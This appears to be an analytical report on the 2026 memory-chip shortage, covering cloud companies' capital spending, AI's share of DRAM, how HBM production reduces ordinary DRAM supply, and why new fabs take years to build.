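Compression did much better when memory was the bottleneck. In *Productionizing TurboQuant on AMD GPUs for KV-Cache-Bound LLM Inference*, Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues (2026) at AMD, which sells AI processors, ran M2.5 on two GPUs with 100 long agent conversations, 32 at a time. With an 8-bit cache, the GPUs kept running out of memory and had to reprocess old text. A 4-bit cache let them handle 63% more tokens per second and cut the typical wait for the first token from 13.9 seconds to 0.9. Getting more work from the same amount of memory is useful to a company that cannot buy as many GPUs as it wants.

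Changes in model design saved far more memory than TurboQuant did. Matsuoka considers cache compression close to its theoretical limit, but that limit applies to storing a given set of numbers, and a model can be designed to store fewer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, puts the model's cache at about 2% of the size of a common grouped-query design's for a million-token text. At that ratio, M2's 254 GB would shrink to about 5 GB. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that shrinks the cache further by sharing it across layers and storing it in 4 bits.

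MiniMax decided against such changes for M2. It tried a design in which some layers consider only the most recent text, but the score on one test with 128,000 tokens fell from 90 to 72, so it kept full attention and the large cache that comes with it. A model with a small cache can still have many parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 748 billion, more than three times as many as M2.

None of this had ended the shortage by the summer. Conventional DRAM prices rose by about 60% in the quarter after Google's post, although they might have risen faster without the savings. Micron's shares recovered and by 7 July were up nearly 230% for the year, according to Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026). Chip shares were falling again that week, but one analyst cited a different worry, that spending on AI infrastructure could not keep growing so fast.

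The effect over several years is less certain. Matsuoka assumes that the data a model reads from memory for each token will fall by 30% a year. At that rate, the number of tokens has to grow by about 43% a year to keep the total data read from falling. Agents could easily produce that much growth, but according to Matsuoka, customers began trying to use fewer tokens in the second quarter of 2026. Matsuoka wanted two more quarters of data before treating that as a lasting change.

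## Cloud companies' spending and data centers' share of memory chips

When they reported results at the end of April 2026, the big four hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet) planned as much as $725 billion in capital spending for the year, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). These plans are only a rough guide to demand for memory, because capital spending also pays for land, buildings and, at Amazon, satellites, and part of the increase came from higher memory prices.

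### What each company planned

Amazon had the largest spending plan, about $200 billion, compared with $128 billion in 2025. It announced the figure in February and kept it in April. Fortune (2026) reported that the money was for AI, robots, semiconductors and satellites.

On 29 April, Microsoft gave its first investment forecast for the calendar year. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, said the company expected to invest roughly $190 billion, including about $25 billion due to higher component prices (Microsoft, 2026). About two thirds of the previous quarter's spending had gone on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. Hood still expected Microsoft to be short of computing capacity until at least the end of 2026.

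Alphabet raised its planned spending range by $5 billion to between $180 billion and $190 billion. The increase covered investment related to Intersect, which it had acquired in March, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). In the first quarter, about 60% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers, and the rest to data centers and networking. In June, Alphabet (2026) told investors that the plan was about six times what it spent in 2022.

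Meta (2026) raised its spending range by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. It attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to the cost of data centers for future years.

The table shows how cloud companies' spending plans changed over the year, in billions of dollars. The figures for early 2026, July and October come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a regular count of their spending.

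| Company | Early 2026 | End of April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (outside estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 630–660 | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

### Why the published totals differ

The total of about $650 billion dates from early 2026 and relied on guesses about Microsoft's spending, because the company had not yet given a figure for the calendar year. Other totals therefore differ slightly. AllMind (2026), a financial news summary, put the total at roughly $670 billion just before the April results. LPL Financial's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* included Oracle as a fifth company and forecast more than $600 billion.

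The $725 billion figure is the sum of the top of each of the original four companies' spending ranges, based on the numbers in Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026). The bottom of the ranges adds up to $695 billion, so "as much as $725 billion" was the accurate wording in May, although later forecasts moved close to that figure.

The figure of over $1 trillion is harder to account for. Deloitte (2026), the consulting firm, expected hyperscalers to spend that much in 2026 and gave $725 billion for the big four alone, but it did not list the other companies. Oracle and SpaceX are obvious candidates. Reuters, cited in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), counted $556.9 billion in spending by the four companies and Oracle from January to September. Fitzgerald's count for the four was just over $515 billion, which suggests about $40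 billion for Oracle, or $55 billion over a full year. SpaceX planned to spend $88.1 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Adding both to the top of the October range gives a little under $900 billion. Deloitte must have counted more companies or expected the big ones to exceed their plans.

LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reported that Bank of America estimated spending of up to $1.163 trillion in 2027. Fitzgerald also thought the four companies were likely to spend $1 trillion that year.

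### The latest guidance

By October, the expected total was $720 billion to $740 billion. It had changed little since May, but some companies' figures had changed more. Amazon added $20 billion in July because memory cost more, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet added $15 billion. Microsoft's figure fell by $15 billion in July because it decided to spread the cost of its data centers over 25 years instead of 15. This accounting change turns more of its future leases into operating leases, which capital spending does not include. Microsoft (2026) said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. Under the definition Microsoft used in April, the expected total in July would have been $735 billion to $760 billion.

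Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, less than the $50 billion it had forecast. According to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), some outside suppliers of computing capacity had delivered late, and Microsoft had not changed its overall plan. Fitzgerald lowered Microsoft's figure for the year to $170 billion.

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and all of them expected to spend more in 2027. Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion in future purchases. But this spending had become harder to fund. Over the first nine months of 2026, the four companies and Oracle spent more on capital projects than the cash their businesses generated, for the first time since 2011.

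### Four kinds of share

In December 2025, TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* reported that AI could effectively take nearly 20% of the world's DRAM supply. In May 2026, TrendForce reported Micron's view that AI demand could exceed half of the memory market that year. The figures differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

A share of bits measures the memory capacity that makers ship, while a share of wafers measures the factory capacity they use. HBM takes a larger share of wafers than of bits because each bit of it needs more silicon. A share of revenue measures what customers pay, so it can change a lot when prices move, even if factories keep making the same chips. Memory's share of data center spending is a percentage of the cloud companies' budgets rather than of the memory industry's output or sales.

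| Published figure for 2026 | Total it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, 9% | DRAM bits | TrendForce |
| HBM, 22% by the end of the year | DRAM wafers at the three largest makers | TrendForce |
| AI, nearly 20% | DRAM supply, adjusted for wafer use | Commercial Times, via TrendForce |
| AI, over 50% | DRAM and NAND market, in bits or revenue | Micron, via TrendForce |
| Memory, about 30% | Hyperscalers' data center investment | SemiAnalysis, via Deloitte |

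High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for a much larger share of DRAM wafers than of bits. TrendForce estimated in June that HBM would use 18% of the three largest makers' DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, 22% at the end of 2026 and 30% at the end of 2027. Its share of bits on those dates would be only 8%, 9% and 13%.

HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in 2026, even though makers were devoting more wafers to it, because the price of conventional DRAM had risen so much. On 29 May, TrendForce (2026) forecast that DRAM revenue would rise 303% to $618.7 billion for the year, which implies about $154 billion in 2025. Combined with Micron's estimate of a $35 billion HBM market in 2025, growing by 40% a year, these figures imply that HBM's share fell from about 23% in 2025 to about 8% in 2026. Using that share to judge how much factory capacity AI was taking would wrongly suggest that the pressure was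 easing.

The "nearly 20%" figure for AI came from Taiwan's Commercial Times, not from TrendForce's own research. The newspaper's sources expected cloud services to use 3 exabytes (3 billion gigabytes) of high-speed memory in 2026, only 7.5% of the total DRAM supply of 40 exabytes when measured in bits. To reflect wafer use, they then counted each bit of HBM as four bits of ordinary DRAM, and each bit of GDDR7 graphics memory as 1.7.

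This estimate probably understates AI's share, because it appears to leave out the ordinary DDR5 in AI servers and in the general-purpose servers that support them. TrendForce's figures imply that HBM alone used about 20% of the big makers' wafers on average over 2026. People who repeat the estimate tend not to mention what it leaves out. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (Ke, 2026), for example, gives it as the share of DRAM wafers that AI applications use. The multiplier of four may also be too high, since Ke puts HBM's use of wafer area at about three times that of DDR5.

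Micron's "over 50%" is AI's share of the industry's "total addressable market", covering both DRAM and NAND. That term usually means potential sales in dollars, but memory makers also forecast demand in bits, and TrendForce's report, which relied on the technology site Wccftech, does not specify which Micron meant. The figure also measures demand, so AI's share of the chips delivered could differ when makers cannot fill every order.

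### Is memory really 30% of data center spending?

The 30% figure comes from an April post by SemiAnalysis, which Deloitte cites along with a forecast of 36% for 2027. Other figures in Deloitte's article suggest a lower number for new AI data centers. Deloitte estimates that memory makes up about a quarter of the parts cost of some high-end AI server racks, and that servers make up about 60% of the cost of a one-gigawatt facility, which multiplies out to about 15%.

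The 30% estimate is possible, but it looks high. Hyperscalers buy ordinary servers and storage as well as AI accelerators, and memory may account for more of the cost of that equipment, so their average could well be above 15%. But if about 60% of their spending goes to servers, memory has to make up half the cost of those servers to reach 30% of the total. Matsuoka puts memory at 40 to 50% of the parts cost of an AI accelerator, but a cloud company pays the full price, including the designer's profit, so memory is a smaller share of what it spends.

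The 30% share can also be tested against memory makers' revenue. If memory made up 30% of the $725 billion, the four companies would spend about $218 billion on it in 2026, nearly as much as the whole memory industry's 2025 sales, which Deloitte puts at $230 billion.

Forecasts of the memory market's size in 2026 rose between February and July. In February, TrendForce's *AI-Fueled Supercycle Propels Memory Market Revenue* (2026) forecast $551.6 billion for all memory. By the end of May, TrendForce's forecast for DRAM alone exceeded that. In July, an executive at Nanya, a Taiwanese DRAM maker, expected $800 billion for DRAM and NAND together, according to TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Sees Memory Market to Reach Record US$800B in 2026* (2026).

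Nanya's figure fits the results so far. DRAM makers and the five largest NAND suppliers took in about $360 billion in the first half of the year, $224 billion of it in the second quarter. If revenue stayed at the second-quarter level for the rest of the year, the annual total would be about $807 billion. Prices rose further in the third quarter, so the total will probably be higher.

On an $800 billion market, $218 billion is 27%. On the February forecast it would have been 40%. The calculation rests on several assumptions:

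- The 30% applies to all capital spending. Deloitte describes it as a share of data center investment, and Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter. Leaving out a similar part of Amazon's annual plan would reduce the $218 billion to about $197 billion.
- The estimate values HBM at the price the memory maker received. If it uses the price a cloud company pays for HBM inside a finished processor, it overstates the memory makers' revenue.
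- Cloud companies record the spending in the same year that memory makers record the sale.

The four companies' 27% share is compatible with Micron's "over 50%" for AI as a whole if Micron meant revenue. Half of an $800 billion market is $400 billion, so at least $182 billion would have to come from other AI buyers, including Oracle, SpaceX, smaller AI cloud companies and Chinese internet companies. That is a large amount. But if memory were only 15% of the four companies' spending, they would buy about $109 billion of it, and the other AI buyers would have to spend more than twice that, which is much harder to believe. So either memory's share of the four companies' spending was well above 15%, or Micron was talking about bits or unfilled demand.

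### OpenAI and the claim of 40%

The common claim that OpenAI takes 40% of the world's DRAM goes back to letters of intent that its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed with Samsung and SK hynix in Seoul in October 2025. The memory was for Stargate, a data center project that OpenAI was developing with Oracle and SoftBank. DIGITIMES reported that Altman wanted as many as 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. That could be up to 40% of global output, according to a Tom's Hardware story cited in TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*, which implies global output of about 2.25 million wafers a month.

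OpenAI said the two makers planned to increase production, "targeting" 900,000 wafer starts a month, Capital Brief reported. Kim Yong-beom, an adviser to South Korea's president, said OpenAI was "seeking to order" that number, according to Contrary Research. Particle News described it as a projected need toward 2029. The letters did not oblige OpenAI to buy any chips or the makers to deliver them, as The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy* pointed out.

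The 40% figure therefore compares the volume OpenAI hoped for in several years' time with world production in 2025. If production grew by a third in the meantime, the same number of wafers would be 30% of output. Later accounts sometimes describe this volume as already bought. In July 2026, for example, Matsuoka cited the reports of 40% in a sentence about memory that Stargate had bought at or near peak prices.

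It is unclear how much memory OpenAI has since ordered or received under the letters. The Korean newspaper MK expected much of the demand to be for HBM, but OpenAI can't have been receiving anything like 900,000 wafers of HBM a month. TrendForce estimates that HBM for all customers will use 22% of the big three's DRAM wafers at the end of 2026. Even 22% of the whole 2.25 million wafers a month would be only about 500,000.

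The letters may still have affected the market. The Deep Dive noted that contract prices surged after the announcement, and other buyers who believed that OpenAI had secured 40% of supply had a reason to order early. But conventional DRAM prices had already begun to recover in the third quarter of 2025, so the letters did not start the rise, and how much they added to it is unknown.

### When spending rises because memory costs more

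Suppose a company buys a server for $100,000, of which $15,000 is for memory. If the price of memory triples and nothing else changes, the same server costs $130,000. The company's capital spending rises by 30% for the same computing power, and memory's share of the cost rises from 15% to about 35%.

Higher component prices raised cloud companies' spending in 2026. They added $25 billion to Microsoft's plan, or 13% of the total, so at the earlier prices it could have bought the same equipment for about $165 billion. Microsoft also expected its spending to rise from $31.9 billion in the first quarter to more than $40 billion in the second, with about $5 billion of the increase coming from prices. Hood told an analyst that she had separated out the price effect to help investors judge volumes. She attributed the $25 billion to components in general, though Tom's Hardware attributed all of it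 to memory. Memory was probably the largest part, and Microsoft's third-quarter spending again included higher memory and storage costs, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

Amazon's extra $20 billion in July was also to cover higher memory prices, as was much of Meta's extra $10 billion in April. Together with Microsoft's figure, these amounts total roughly $50 billion, about a sixth of the increase in the four companies' spending between 2025 and 2026.

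That is probably too low, because Alphabet gave no figure for the effect of prices, and the increases at Amazon and Meta include only the rise in costs since their previous forecasts. Memory was already much more expensive by early 2026 than it had been for most of 2025, so their original plans included some of the price rise.

If average memory prices had tripled since 2025, higher prices would account for about $145 billion of the $218 billion above, or nearly half of the total increase in capital spending. This is a rough upper estimate, and the true figure should be well below it, because HBM did not rise in price and 30% looks high for memory's share of spending.

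Higher spending plans are therefore weaker evidence of growing demand for memory than they appear. Amazon raised its plan by $20 billion in July to cover higher memory prices. Because higher prices caused that increase, it shouldn't be counted as new demand that drove prices up. The increase does show that Amazon was willing to pay more rather than cut its order, which helps explain why memory makers could keep raising prices.

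## How high-bandwidth memory reduces the supply of ordinary DRAM

AI data centers need both HBM and ordinary server DRAM, and memory makers produce the two from the same wafers. A gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much of a wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5, so a maker that moves wafers from DDR5 to HBM gives up about three gigabytes of DDR5 for every gigabyte of HBM it gains.

### How makers build HBM

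An HBM stack is made from DRAM dies, the individual chips on a wafer. The maker etches tiny holes through the silicon and fills them with metal so data and power can travel up and down the stack. It grinds the wafer thin, cuts out the dies and bonds 8, 12 or 16 of them on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor.

Each of these steps reduces the number of working bits per wafer. The holes and the circuits for the wide data path take up space that could hold memory cells. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data lines, compared with 64 on a standard DDR5 module. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) say an HBM3E die (the generation before HBM4) is roughly twice the size of a DDR5 die with the same capacity. A wafer therefore holds about half as many HBM3E dies, and each is more likely to contain a defect because it is larger.

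Thinning the dies causes further losses. The dies in SK hynix's first 12-high HBM3 stacks were 30 micrometres thick, less than half the width of a typical human hair, and silicon cracks and warps easily at that thickness. A company that makes its own base dies, as Micron does for HBM4, also uses silicon on them without adding memory capacity, because base dies store none of the customer's data.

Stacking dies increases losses, because one bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack. If each die has a 99% chance of surviving the process, only 89% of 12-die stacks and 85% of 16-die stacks will work. Makers test dies before stacking them, but a fault that appears afterwards can waste all the good dies in the stack.

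### The trade ratio

The trade ratio is the number of HBM wafers needed to produce as many bits as one DDR5 wafer made with the same generation of manufacturing process. Micron put it at more than two in December 2023. Three months later, Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024) raised it to about three across the industry. HBM's larger die accounts for a factor of two, so the other production steps must lose about a third of the remaining bits.

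The figure is an estimate from a company that sells both products, and a high ratio supports its case to investors that memory will stay scarce. The wafer and bit shares given earlier, which are estimates from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), allow a rough check. At the end of 2025, HBM used 18% of wafers to make 8% of bits, or 2.25% of wafers for each 1% of bits. All other DRAM used the remaining 82% of wafers to make 92% of bits, or about 0.89% of wafers for each 1% of bits. By these estimates, HBM used about 2.5 times as much wafer capacity per bit as other DRAM.

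| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

These ratios are a little lower than Micron's, partly because "all other DRAM" includes older products with fewer bits per wafer. The bit shares are rounded, so the 2026 ratio could be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.0. The ratios still support a figure of about three.

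HBM needs more wafer capacity per bit than ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising with HBM4. Manish Bhatia of Micron said on 20 May 2026 that HBM needed more than three times as much and that the multiple grew with each generation, according to Otto (2026), in *Micron*. Dafinchi's *MU (2025 - Q3)*, a summary of Micron's results, puts the multiple for HBM4 above three and "moving towards 4", but it is a weaker source than the company's own remarks. If that figure is right, the multiplier of four that Taiwan's Commercial Times used suits HBM4 better than HBM3E.

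### A worked example

Suppose memory makers use 23 out of every 100 wafers for HBM, close to TrendForce's forecast for the end of 2026, and each of those wafers yields a third as many bits as a DDR5 wafer. Counting the output of one DDR5 wafer as one unit, the total is:

77 + (23 ÷ 3) = 84.7 units

With HBM, the makers get a total of 84.7 units, about 15% less than the 100 they would get without it. HBM accounts for 7.7 of the 84.7 units, or 9%. Phone makers cannot use HBM, so the supply available to them is the 77 units of ordinary DRAM, 23% less than the 100 units without HBM.

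If the trade ratio rises to four and AI companies still need the same 7.7 units of HBM, makers have to use 31 wafers to make it instead of 23. Output of ordinary DRAM then falls to 69 units.

The example ignores differences in how many bits wafers hold. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports that a wafer made with Samsung's newest DRAM process, 1c, holds about 70% more bits than one made with its older 1a process. How much ordinary DRAM a maker gives up therefore depends on which production lines it uses for HBM. The example also assumes that makers would have had the same 100 wafers without HBM. They might have had fewer, since Micron said its 2024 investment was slightly higher than planned mainly because of HBM3E.

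More importantly, the example compares two versions of the same year, so it leaves out the annual growth in DRAM output. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) forecast that the industry's DRAM bit shipments would rise by a percentage in the low 20s in 2026. If HBM's share of bits goes from 8% to 9%, the supply of ordinary DRAM still grows by about a fifth, though HBM makes that growth smaller than it would otherwise have been.

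### DDR4, server modules and SSDs

Some kinds of ordinary memory became scarcer because makers were also changing what they produced with their remaining capacity. In mid-2025, Micron told customers that it would stop most DDR4 and LPDDR4 shipments in two to three quarters, according to *Q3-25 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, a summary on an investors' forum. Micron did not make either type with its two newest processes, and DDR4 brought in only a low single-digit percentage of its revenue. It was already rationing DDR4 among customers who still wanted large quantities.

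Micron kept some production going for customers with long-lived products. In December it said it was investing in its Virginia fab to supply DDR4 and LPDDR4X to car and industrial companies for the long term. Taiwanese makers such as Nanya and Winbond also helped make up the shortfall, but their combined first-quarter revenue, as reported by DRAMeXchange, was only about $2.1 billion, or 2% of the industry's total.

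The retirement of DDR4 was particularly difficult for makers of cheap PCs. Ke explains that a standard DDR5 module needs at least eight chips, and eight of today's common 16-gigabit chips add up to 16 GB. PC makers that wanted only 8 GB had usually been able to buy a DDR4 module instead.

DRAMeXchange reported that in the second quarter of 2026, makers were giving priority to high-capacity server modules when allocating newer types of DRAM, which left less for PC and phone makers. Micron's results show the same shift a little earlier. In the quarter it reported in March, its unit for phones and PCs shipped fewer bits than in the previous quarter, while its unit for data centers other than the hyperscalers' shipped more.

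NAND followed a similar pattern. Micron's NAND shipments rose by only a low single-digit percentage in that quarter, but its revenue from data center NAND more than doubled. Average NAND prices rose by a percentage in the high 70s, so unless data center prices rose much faster than that, Micron was sending more of its NAND to data centers. Micron said in June that its data center SSD revenue exceeded $5 billion in the following quarter. Samsung also said its sales strategy for both DRAM and NAND centred on AI products.

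HBM competes with NAND for space in clean rooms, the halls with filtered air where memory makers build chips, although it does not use NAND wafers. Micron said some of its competitors were converting NAND clean rooms to DRAM.

### HBM becomes the less profitable product

A common explanation of the shortage is that makers moved wafers to HBM because it earned more. HBM did earn more in the second quarter of 2025, when HBM3E sold for over four times the price of DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). With a trade ratio of three, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer, so at four times the price, an HBM wafer brought in a third more.

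By early 2026 the position had reversed. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) explains that Nvidia began negotiating its 2026 HBM purchases in May 2025, before DRAM prices surged. Buyers had more bargaining power then, and the first prices they agreed were well below those of 2025. A new supplier had also entered the market, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026). In December TrendForce expected makers to renegotiate and get a slight price increase, but DRAMeXchange reported in June that HBM contract prices had fallen in 2026.

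Conventional DRAM prices nearly doubled in the first quarter. TrendForce estimated that, from that quarter on, a wafer of 64 GB DDR5 server modules brought in more revenue and more profit than a wafer of HBM.

Reported prices suggest that the gap was large. Samsung's HBM3E sold for roughly $1.50 per gigabit, or $12 per gigabyte, according to The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026). Saleem, in *Samsung Q1 2026 Earnings*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about $10 per gigabyte for LPDDR5, a type of memory used in phones. If the trade ratio for LPDDR5 is also about three, a wafer of LPDDR5 brought in around two and a half times as much as a wafer of HBM3E. The comparison is rough because the prices come from different sources and LPDDR5 is not the same product as DDR5.

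According to Financial News (2026), Samsung confirmed to analysts on 30 April that conventional DRAM had become more profitable than HBM. Samsung said this was because the industry usually negotiates HBM prices once a year and conventional DRAM prices every quarter. At Micron, the unit that sells HBM had a gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) of 66% in the quarter reported in December, compared with 54% for the phone and PC unit. One quarter later, the HBM unit's margin was 74% and the phone and PC unit's was 79%. The HBM unit also sells other memory to hyperscalers, so HBM's own margin could have been lower than 74%.

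### Why makers did not switch back

Samsung acknowledged on the same call that some outsiders thought it should sell more server DDR5 and less HBM. One obstacle was that makers had already sold their HBM. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on price and volume for all the HBM it would make in 2026, so moving those wafers to DDR5 would have meant breaking those agreements.

HBM customers were also important buyers of other memory products. Samsung, for example, was selling Nvidia both HBM4 and server modules made of low-power DRAM for the Vera Rubin platform. Since AI servers use HBM alongside ordinary DRAM and SSDs, a maker that cut back on HBM could have reduced demand for its more profitable products.

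Equipment was probably a weaker obstacle. HBM3E and DDR5 compete for the same wafer capacity, so a maker could in principle start more DDR5 wafers, but its machines for making vertical connections and stacking dies would stand idle. Makers were still adding such equipment. TrendForce's *2026 Global HBM Market Forecast* (2026) described DRAM expansion as focused on HBM, and Micron was building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore that it expected to contribute meaningfully in 2027.

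Makers could also expect to charge much more for HBM in 2027. Talks over that year's supplies began in the second quarter of 2026, and the high price of DDR5 let makers credibly threaten to use their wafers for other products. In July, Han (2026) reported in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that prices could more than double, according to industry sources. By late September, TrendForce forecast a 121% rise in the average HBM price, and Samsung was reportedly asking $4 to $5 per gigabit for HBM4, around three times the price of its HBM3E. Leaving HBM in 2026 to earn more from DDR5 would have put those 2027 sales at risk.

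TrendForce reported in December 2025 that some unnamed suppliers were moving some capacity towards DDR5, but it still expected HBM's overall share of wafers to rise during 2026. Samsung expected its HBM revenue to more than triple that year, according to The Investor's *HBM revenue seen growing more than threefold in 2026*. Digital Today reported that, when asked about the reversal in profits, Samsung talked of a "balanced product mix" and SK hynix of redesigning its long-term agreements, neither of which amounts to a retreat from HBM.

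### How much of the shortage HBM explains

In its May report on HBM, TrendForce says that HBM crowded out conventional DRAM and pushed the wider market into shortage. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), published in February, attributed the sharp rise in conventional DRAM prices to "aggressive additional orders" from cloud companies, which were building general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. The two explanations are compatible, but the May report emphasizes reduced supply, while the February one emphasizes higher demand.

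The timing of the price surge suggests that server demand contributed more than HBM. Micron warned in December 2023, and again in early 2025, that HBM would hold back the supply of other DRAM. Conventional DRAM prices did not surge until the second half of 2025, when server orders were growing much faster than expected. Between September and December, Micron raised its estimate of growth in server shipments for 2025 from 10% to a percentage in the high teens.

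In March 2024 Micron expected demand for DRAM bits to grow by a mid-teens percentage a year over the medium term. The supply of ordinary DRAM was on course to grow by about a fifth in 2026, even after manufacturers had set aside wafers for HBM. That would have been more than enough if demand had grown as Micron expected.

HBM's expansion during 2026 was also small compared with the rise in prices. An increase from 18% to 22% of wafers leaves ordinary DRAM with 78 of every 100 wafers instead of 82, a loss of about 5%. Even a small loss can raise prices a lot when buyers will pay almost anything, but this one probably would not have tripled them without a surge in demand.

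The effect looks larger when the baseline is a world without HBM, where ordinary DRAM output in the worked example would be 30% higher. Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of its key customers' demand, so it would have needed 50 to 100% more memory to fill all their orders. An extra 30% would have closed roughly 30 to 60% of that gap, or more if some orders were duplicates. Without HBM, however, there would also have been far fewer AI servers that needed ordinary DRAM.

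Server demand therefore seems to be the main reason prices surged when they did, while HBM left manufacturers with much less ordinary DRAM to meet that demand. HBM's effect on supply could grow in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM to take 30% of wafers by the end of that year, which would reduce the wafers available for ordinary DRAM by another 10%, twice the reduction in 2026.

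## Why factories could not catch up, and whether makers held back supply

Memory makers can increase output by making denser chips on existing production lines, so that each wafer holds more bits, or by building new clean rooms to process more wafers. Neither could end the shortage by May 2026, because denser chips now bring smaller gains than they used to and a new fab takes years to build. These limits do not explain why the makers had not started more fabs earlier, and some American buyers accuse them of agreeing to keep supply short.

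### Denser chips add less than they used to

A DRAM cell stores one bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. For decades, makers fitted more bits on each wafer by shrinking both parts. According to Patel and colleagues, density grew about 100-fold per decade when the industry was progressing fastest, but only about twofold in the past ten years. The capacitors are now nearly 100 times as tall as they are wide, and each holds only tens of thousands of electrons, a charge that becomes harder to distinguish from electrical noise as it shrinks.

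A 100-fold gain in chip density over ten years is about 58% a year, while a doubling is about 7%. Micron needed 50 to 100% more memory to fill its key customers' orders. Denser chips alone would have provided that in 11 to 18 months at the old pace, but would take six to ten years at the recent pace.

Makers can beat 7% in a single year by converting many older lines at once. The industry expected to ship a little over 20% more DRAM bits and about 20% more NAND bits in 2026, according to MarketBeat (2026). Micron told analysts in December 2025 that conversions to newer processes would provide most of the year's growth, according to StatementDog's Chinese-language transcript, *美光科技 (MU) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. But a maker can convert a line from one process to the next only once. It has to replace machines during the change, and a smaller share of the new chips work at first, so output can fall before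 it rises.

Conversions also use up clean room space, because newer processes need more machines for the same number of wafers. In AllMind's *Q2 2026 Micron Technology Inc Post-Earnings Call*, Micron's Manish Bhatia gave this as one reason for building a new NAND fab in Singapore. Some of the space in a new fab therefore only replaces what newer machines have taken up in old ones.

### How long a new fab takes

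A memory maker has to design the building, get permits, put up the shell and fit out the clean room before it can install any machines. After the first wafers come out, engineers spend months reducing defects while customers test the chips. The maker then adds machines in stages, so a factory can take a year or more after its first wafers to make much difference to world supply.

A new fab typically takes three to four years from groundbreaking to first wafers. Micron broke ground in New York in January 2026 and expected the fab to start producing in 2030. In Singapore, it planned on about two and a half years. The quickest option was to buy a building that already had a clean room, as Micron did in Tongluo, Taiwan, where it expected useful output about 18 months after announcing the deal.

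The table lists the main projects, with the dates that companies had given by May 2026.

| Project | Product | Expected first output | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, Yongin, South Korea | DRAM | February 2027 | Early 2026 |
| Micron, first Idaho fab | DRAM | Mid-2027 | December 2025 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Second half of 2027 | January 2026 |
| Micron, Singapore | NAND | Second half of 2028 | January 2026 |
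| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Memory | 2028 | November 2025 |
| Micron, second Idaho fab | DRAM | After 2028 | September 2025 |
| Micron, New York | DRAM | 2030 | January 2026 |

Contrary Research gives the SK hynix date as when the plant would come online, which may mean the opening of the clean room rather than the first wafers. None of these projects could add to supply in 2026.

Companies could bring the dates forward only a little. In September 2025 Micron expected the first Idaho wafers in the second half of 2027. By December it had sped up construction and ordered equipment early, but this gained only a few months. On its June 2026 call, Micron cited permits and a lack of skilled workers among the obstacles to faster expansion, according to a transcript on Moomoo. Goldman Sachs analysts still thought in late October that it would be difficult to increase capacity meaningfully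 before 2028, according to *Hawks Flying In Formation* (2026), an article from the financial blog ZeroHedge reposted by Freedom Bunker.

### Chinese makers and export controls

China's CXMT was expanding its DDR5 output rapidly with state support, as Tom's Hardware's *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits* noted in July. But it had no more than about 8% of DRAM revenue in early 2026, based on what was left after the shares of the three big makers and their Taiwanese rivals. Even a 50% increase in its output within a year would have raised world supply by roughly 4% at most.

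American export controls make it harder for Chinese memory makers to expand. Rules introduced in October 2022 restrict the sale of equipment to Chinese fabs that make DRAM at 18 nanometres or finer, or NAND with 128 layers or more. CXMT and its NAND counterpart YMTC can still equip new fabs with older or Chinese-made machines. These machines generally produce fewer working bits per wafer, so a new Chinese fab adds less memory than expected from its wafer capacity.

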